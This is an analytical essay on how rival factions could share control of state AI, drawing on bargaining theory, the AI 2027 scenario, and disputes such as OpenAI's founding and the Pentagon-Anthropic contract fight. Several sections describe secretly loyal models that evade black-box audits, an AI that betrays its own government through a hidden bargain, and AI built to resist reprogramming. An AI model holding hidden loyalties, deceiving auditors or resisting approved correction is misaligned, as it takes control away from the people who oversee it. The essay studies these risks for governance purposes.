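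States have made concessions of this kind. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by negotiating over the missiles themselves, which would have strengthened the Soviet position once they were ready to fire. India and Pakistan withdrew troops from their border in 2002.

Chadefaux argues that if a war does follow a shift in power, such negotiations must have been impossible or have required too great a sacrifice. One cause is third parties. A ministry that held back its best AI to reassure the army might leave the country exposed to a foreign enemy. Another is that some sources of power have other uses. The basic proof assumes that weapons are useful only in a fight, but a system that can plan mass arrests might also run the tax office, and a faction would lose a great deal by giving it up.

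Some sources of power are also hard to hand over gradually. Powell discusses an earlier result by Fearon about two states bargaining over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding and they never fight. But if a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass, would suddenly make its owner much stronger, the weaker state may go to war to keep it. Factions could trade budgets and appointments a little at a time, but sole power to retrain the army's AI would shift power suddenly, so the weaker faction might fight to keep the other from getting it.

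### Holding the stronger side to its word

Forethought considers how the United States and China could enforce a deal without a higher authority. It first suggests that they grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches before these become large. This works only if each side can see what the other has, cares enough about the future, and is safe from any single decisive breach. American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections to let each side see the other's weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both countries stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from cheating.

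Two factions could do something similar if each kept a way to disable the other's AI that would also disable its own. This would fail if one of them could secretly build the technology for a decisive breach, which Forethought thinks may be fairly easy.

Forethought's second option is to renegotiate in stages, perhaps every twenty years, but a side that had pulled ahead could then dictate the next agreement. Powell's argument implies that the weaker side would also have a reason to fight before the agreement expires if it expects to be much weaker by then.

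Third, each side could bind itself with AI that would carry out a threat even after its leaders had lost any reason to do so. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system did this crudely for nuclear retaliation, but AI could match the response to the size of the breach. A faction might even install a system that would damage its own forces if it broke the deal. Its rivals would need to verify that the system worked this way, which Forethought thinks might be difficult.

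The fourth option is the jointly built enforcer, which would be safe from capture only if its AI proved as tamper-proof as Forethought hopes. The two sides could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. Factions in one country already share a treasury and a territory, so some of this merging is already done. If the army relied on the ministry for chips and the ministry relied on the army for electricity, a fight would do more damage to both.

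Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work between great powers but is more hopeful than not, partly because they could combine several methods. Whichever methods they chose would be a continuing expense. According to Powell, peace can also fail if guarding against attack is more expensive than fighting, even if power never shifts. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. If inspectors, duplicate staff and slow decisions used up 10 per cent of state AI's value each year, and capturing it would destroy only 5 per cent, at least one faction might prefer to attempt capture.

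### Making defeat bearable

Parties in established democracies give up power peacefully without an enforcer of this kind. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global problems, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that democracies avoid coups because rival factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. A party that loses an election expects the winners to treat it tolerably. Keeping military leaders out of party politics also helps.

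Another of Powell's models supports the idea that the treatment of losers matters, because leaders have less reason to gamble on keeping office if they would still get a larger share of resources after losing it. In the model, a ruling faction must choose between settling with a foreign country and going to war, and a victory would help it stay in power. Suppose its country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and victory would raise the faction's chance of keeping office from 50 to 90 per cent. Powell's formula implies that no settlement can satisfy both the ruling faction and the foreign country if whoever is out of office gets only 20 per cent of the country's resources, but that they can settle if the share is 30 per cent.

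Shulman expects AI to upset this arrangement by replacing the people whose loyalties protect it. The AI would then have to provide that protection, and the factions would have to agree on what it should do. He proposes that they jointly examine how it would behave under different principles, above all in a constitutional crisis. In Latin America, presidents, congresses and supreme courts have sometimes deadlocked until the military picked a side. An automated army might face the same choice, and its designers would have to prepare it for that.

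Politicians could not do this examination themselves, so each faction would need experts it trusted to do it. Shulman, discussing AI that gives factual advice, imagines computer scientists of the left and the right who each train or inspect a model and then compare results. If they independently reached the same answer, politicians would have good reason to believe it. Factions could examine the army's AI the same way, with their own experts present during training and testing.

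Shulman also wants a large supermajority to approve the principles that govern such AI, and any change to them. He points to the US Federal Election Commission, where both parties have seats because neither would trust the other to referee elections alone. But the commission's members have often deadlocked, because no party may hold more than three of its six seats and most important decisions need four votes.

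A supermajority requirement gives little protection against a coalition that already has a supermajority, as Mexico's opposition learned in 2024. Factions would be safer with a rule that required consent from each of the main rivals, however many seats they held, although this would also let any one of them block sensible changes.

Shulman also suggested that courts might have to rule on violations very quickly, and that countries might hold elections more often when technology was changing ten or a hundred times faster than usual. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the United States would probably need a constitutional amendment to change its election schedule. Factions that wanted these protections would therefore have to start work on them long before they needed them.

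### A committee of rivals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a fictional scenario intended as a forecast. In the more hopeful of its two endings, a group of rivals agrees to share control of very powerful AI. The scenario can suggest how such a bargain might work, but it is not evidence that real rivals would make one.

In the story, the US government merges the leading AI companies into one project in late 2027. Company bosses and government officials lead it together, under the president. Many of them dislike one another. They realise whoever commands the AI could soon control the country. The written specification for the AI's behaviour is vague about whose orders come first. A few of the leaders fantasise about making the AI secretly loyal to themselves and taking over.

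None of the rivals tries to secretly make the AI loyal to their own side. Some have scruples, while others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI would betray them. They would also have to deceive the researchers who are still trying to make the AI safe, and a secret loyalty is harder to hide now that the project has gone back to models that reason in readable English.

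They settle on a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the specification, which now also tells the AI not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems. Every member can use staff and AI assistants to help read all records of conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly ask for advice on defeating the others.

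The 2028 presidential election tests the bargain. The committee's AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the members support different candidates, and the open records prevent secret help. They agree to give both major parties the same access. Some agree on principle, and all of them know that a colleague could report any less fair arrangement to Congress, the courts or the press.

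The members accept the committee mostly because they fear betrayal and exposure, and less because they are uncertain who would win a struggle. Their restraint therefore resembles that of a dictator whose allies could still rebel. It could weaken as the AI replaces accomplices and finds plans that are very unlikely to fail.

*AI 2027* leaves open what happens next. Ambitious members might expel those who object or buy them off with small concessions. Some might seize power because they fear that a wider group would uncover their past crimes. A split in the committee could instead let Congress take control, and power might then spread further. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible and think the members would probably settle the matter among themselves in 2028, possibly without the public noticing. Although the committee protects its members from one another, everyone else has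 little protection if the members unite.

Kokotajlo's team does not recommend this course, and in 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about what they think should happen instead. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree in this scenario on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040, with a decade spent making AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the process reversible.

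### AI that refuses unauthorised orders

A court commands no force, but AI that does the army's work could itself refuse an unauthorised order. Such refusals could remove the cause of the breakdown in Powell's model. In the earlier example, the ministry's new system threatened the army because the ministry could use it in a fight. If the system would not act against the army without the army's consent, it could make the country much stronger without making the ministry more likely to defeat the army. The ministry could then still keep its promises, because it would have no new way to profit from breaking them.

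The protection works only if no faction can retrain or replace the AI alone, so Shulman wants it to resist illegal reprogramming as well as illegal orders. But AI that resists changes could be dangerous if its developers had made a mistake. It would have to accept corrections that the factions had approved together but no others, and the factions would need a reliable way to show it that they had all agreed.

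Replacing the shared system may be harder to prevent than retraining it, because the ministry could leave it untouched and secretly train another one. An agreement would therefore have to cover the large data centres where a faction could do this, and any human troops who could seize those centres.

The AI would also face cases in which the law was unclear. *AI 2027* mentions two options: the AI could follow its best interpretation of the law, or stay out of the crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Staying out would favour whichever faction had more soldiers, and would be impossible once the army had no human soldiers. Following its best interpretation would give great influence to whoever had taught the AI to interpret the law, which is another reason for rivals to insist on approving the AI's principles together.

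### Checking whom the AI serves

An AI with a secret loyalty would defeat all these arrangements, even if votes were equal and records were open. Researchers study detection by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two such projects from 2025, one on hidden objectives and the other on secret knowledge. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) applied the same method to loyalty to a particular politician. Tests that only questioned the models mostly missed it. Knowing who was supposed to benefit helped, but most attempts still failed. Searching the training data for suspicious examples worked better, although it became less precise when those examples were rare. The paper also cites earlier work in which auditors recovered some hidden objectives by studying a model's internal workings.

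These were fairly small models with one narrow kind of loyalty, so the results are weak evidence of how often auditors would catch a loyalty in a leading system. They do suggest that a faction should not accept a finished system based on an interview with it. A faction would at least know which rivals to suspect, but it would learn more from the training data, which it would need to access before the system was complete.

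Such access may be practical. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China could place human auditors in each other's AI laboratories. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save records of experiments. Rival factions in one country could send inspectors to the same company more easily than two great powers could. But the inspectors would probably need AI to help read so many records, and each faction would have to trust that AI as well.

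*AI 2027* describes an extreme case of how shared control could fail. The American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty and jointly design a new AI to enforce it, along with chips that will run nothing else. Chinese leaders believe the new AI will uphold the treaty, but it also enforces a secret bargain in which their own AI has betrayed them. Joint design doesn't protect them because they left the checking to their own AI, whose loyalty they had misjudged.

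Even a small suspicion can make shared AI unattractive. In the earlier payoff example, shared control was worth 68 to the governing party if it worked and −200 if the rival had captured the system. Suppose that keeping human soldiers and police, who are slower and more expensive but can refuse orders, is worth 60. The party should keep them if it sees more than a 3 per cent chance that the AI secretly serves its rival. A rival with the same doubts would reach the same conclusion, so the two could agree to leave people in enough posts to stop a coup. They could check this agreement fairly easily, because counting soldiers is much easier than detecting secret loyalties.

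Factions could also buy systems from different developers and require two of those systems to approve any major operation, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. This protection would be weaker than it looked if the developers had used the same data, or if one company's AI had written much of the other's code.

Poor verification harms honest factions too. A ministry that had not tampered with the army's AI could not prove it, and a nervous rival might try to capture the system first. The factions could avoid this by delaying automation until their auditors could check for tampering more reliably, but leaders facing a foreign enemy with an automated army might refuse to wait.

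## How rivals have behaved so far in disputes over who controls AI

No government has yet automated its army, so no factions have had to decide whether to share command of one. The closest disputes so far concern a company, a military contract and several draft laws. Emails and court rulings show fairly clearly what the parties did, but their motives are harder to determine because most of them had several reasons for acting.

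### OpenAI's founders in 2017

OpenAI's founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they later defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and they quarrelled over who would control it. But OpenAI is a company, not a state, and its founders had no police or army. One of them, Elon Musk, eventually sued the others, so many of their messages are public. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v Altman* gathers messages from the court documents and OpenAI's blog posts.

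OpenAI's founders feared a rival from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later he suggested that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it when the answer wasn't obvious.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. On 28 August, Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between them, noted the terms Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted. They would let Elon Musk have nearly full control at first if he gave the company enough of his time. But they wanted power to be spread more widely after two or three years, and they didn't want any one person to have absolute control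 of AGI. They also wondered whether there was a way to overrule Musk if everyone else disagreed with him. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

Musk wanted 50 to 60 per cent of the shares, and Brockman thought Musk would hardly negotiate on this. On 13 September Musk proposed a board with seven seats. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen members. At sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

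Musk's promise to give up control depended on people he would choose himself. Under his proposal, a new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing board members. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could have blocked every new director and kept him in the majority permanently. Musk wrote the email after midnight and said he was very tired, and a proper contract might have fixed this problem.

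A week later Brockman and Sutskever backed out. They told Musk the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but they feared he would change his mind once the company made real progress. Musk had told them their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

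Brockman and Sutskever were describing a commitment problem, because they doubted Musk would keep his promise once the company's success gave him less reason to. Their answer about leaving also supports the view that power-sharing depends on allies who can punish a leader. In 2017 they could hurt Musk by walking out, but they expected to lose that leverage as the technology improved.

The same email counts against the idea that rivals bargain best before anyone knows who will win, because uncertainty had made Brockman and Sutskever careless about the terms. They admitted that they had not thought seriously about control because success seemed too remote, and that the prospect of making money within a few years had also influenced them.

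Self-protection explains part of Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman's behaviour, since they would have been the weaker partners. But they also offered to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. People who only wanted protection would probably not do that, so they seem to have cared about the principle of shared control too. They also distrusted Altman, and asked him why he cared so much about being chief executive.

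Musk's motives are less clear. *The truth Elon left out*, which OpenAI wrote as his opponent in a lawsuit, recalls him saying that he needed full control because he had suffered without it before, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. His own emails do not suggest that he was nearly certain of success, as a faction had to be for capture to be worthwhile in the earlier payoff example. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" compared with Google, and he soon endorsed a plan to attach it to his car company, Tesla. He may have wanted sole command because he thought a divided company had no chance.

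Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit board. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

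OpenAI was founded partly out of fear that one company would control AGI, but disputes inside it helped to create more competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. OpenAI's founders could leave and build another AI project, whereas the committee members in the *AI 2027* scenario have to settle their quarrels because they share one.

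The 2026 trial settled little about who had been right. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person advisory jury found on 18 May that he had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not rule on OpenAI's complaint that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. The emails are good evidence of what each founder demanded, but no court has decided whose account of the motives is true.

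### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out with Anthropic, which had supplied it with AI since 2024. According to ASIS's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic*, the contract barred the department from using Anthropic's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

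Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of the dispute on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this, and the company refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services.

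Hegseth had based the two designations on different laws, and the courts that reviewed them disagreed. In late August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation against a critic. She observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one.

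The majority's reasons were that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

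Neither side was proposing shared control. Anthropic's limits came from a private contract, and the company had already loosened its terms for national security customers. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Campaigners who opposed Hegseth partly agreed, writing in a letter covered by Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) that protecting constitutional rights was Congress's job and that Americans should not have to rely on a company to do it. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit if the executive decides what is lawful and judges defer to it on national security.

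According to insurance theory, a government that feels secure will refuse limits, as this one did. Its demand fell short of an attempt at full capture, though, because it would not have stopped a Democratic president from taking over the AI under the same contracts. In the earlier payoff example, the governing party did far worse by leaving the AI to whoever won the election than by accepting limits. Republican leaders may have thought defeat unlikely or not very dangerous, or they may not have considered their successors at all.

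Military need explains the Pentagon's demand just as well. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that overly constrained AI could shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. If Judge Lin was right, anger at a critic explains the severity of the punishment.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so immediate profit is an unlikely explanation for its refusal. It may also have been protecting its reputation with customers and staff. The company gave a practical reason as well as a moral one, saying that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

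The dispute also shows that a company can do little to punish a government by withholding its AI if the government can easily buy something similar elsewhere. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic was resisting, according to a news report on techyes (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

While its lawsuits continued, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal law on AI safety in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.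 No other agency or official could suspend a model.

The court would owe the department no deference. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, because it sets standards for the outside evaluators who check models, while under Anthropic's draft evaluators could certify themselves.

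Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that would override state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar for using it should not be so high that the government never does. Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously, but thinks the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

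The draft looks a little like insurance. Hashim reads it as an attempt by Anthropic, which the government had just punished, to get an independent judge in place before the next dispute. The rule against deference would give Anthropic the kind of review that the D.C. Circuit majority had declined to give it. But any AI company would like its products to be hard to block, whether or not it had quarrelled with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic was putting its business interests first, and the draft alone cannot show which explanation is right.

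Insurance theory also concerns people who limit their own power, and Anthropic had no government power to give up. The draft would limit the government's control over companies but not its own use of AI. Cimino said the draft would not replace other national security powers, so it probably would not stop the Pentagon from excluding Claude again. It could even make capture by a company's own executives easier, because a high legal barrier would slow a government trying to stop them. Forethought considers executives the people most likely to plant secret loyalties.

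### Who in Congress wants limits

Most proposals to limit the government's own AI have come from Democrats, the party out of power, as insurance theory predicts. Senator Mark Warner's office called on Congress to enact "strong, binding" rules on AI in national security. Senator Edward Markey told Hegseth in his *Letter to DoD on AI vendor intimidation* (2026) that decisions to use deadly force must remain in human hands. By March 2026, Elissa Slotkin had introduced a bill to limit the Defense Department's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and Adam Schiff was preparing one to put Anthropic's limits into law.

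At least one Republican also objected to the Pentagon's ultimatum. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) quotes Senator Thom Tillis, who complained that the argument was taking place in public. Tillis had already decided not to seek re-election, so he had less to fear from party leaders than most of his colleagues did.

A law like Schiff's would come closer to shared control than Anthropic's contract did, because neither the president nor a company could change it alone. But an opposition party gives up no power when it asks for limits, since they restrict the party in government. Asking for them may also win votes. Warner pointed out in his statement that most Americans oppose unsupervised autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. A better test of support for shared control is whether the same politicians accept limits while their own party governs.

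Democrats' record in office is mixed. In April 2023, when Joe Biden was president, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill, co-sponsored by Elizabeth Warren, to deny funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. This is some evidence that they acted on principle, but the bill would mainly have written existing Pentagon policy into law, so Biden's government would have given up very little. In October 2024, Biden's administration prohibited security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, but it did so through executive rules, which a later president could withdraw.

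The Democrats left office without passing a law that imposed Anthropic's two limits on the military. This is somewhat hard for insurance theory to explain, because they faced a close election against an opponent many of them regarded as dangerous. But Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from January 2023, and AI was much weaker then, so few politicians can have thought it would decide who held power.

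Republicans in office have supported AI laws too, but mostly to control companies. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI, and Trahan joined after Anthropic announced a model with striking hacking abilities. Semafor reports that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on another safety bill, which Cruz has said would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. These efforts show that the parties can bargain over AI, but not that either will accept limits on a government it leads.

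No ruling faction is clearly known to have put binding limits on its own state AI because it feared losing power. This is only weak evidence against insurance theory, because a hostile successor would gain much less from today's systems than from an obedient automated force.

Vice-President J. D. Vance has called for keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites him in asking Congress to guarantee, in the annual defence bill, that members of the armed forces have the final say over lethal autonomous weapons. A Republican majority that imposed such a rule on a Republican president would be limiting its own side. Calling the rule insurance would also require evidence that those who voted for it were thinking about the next government, since they might simply share Vance's moral objection.
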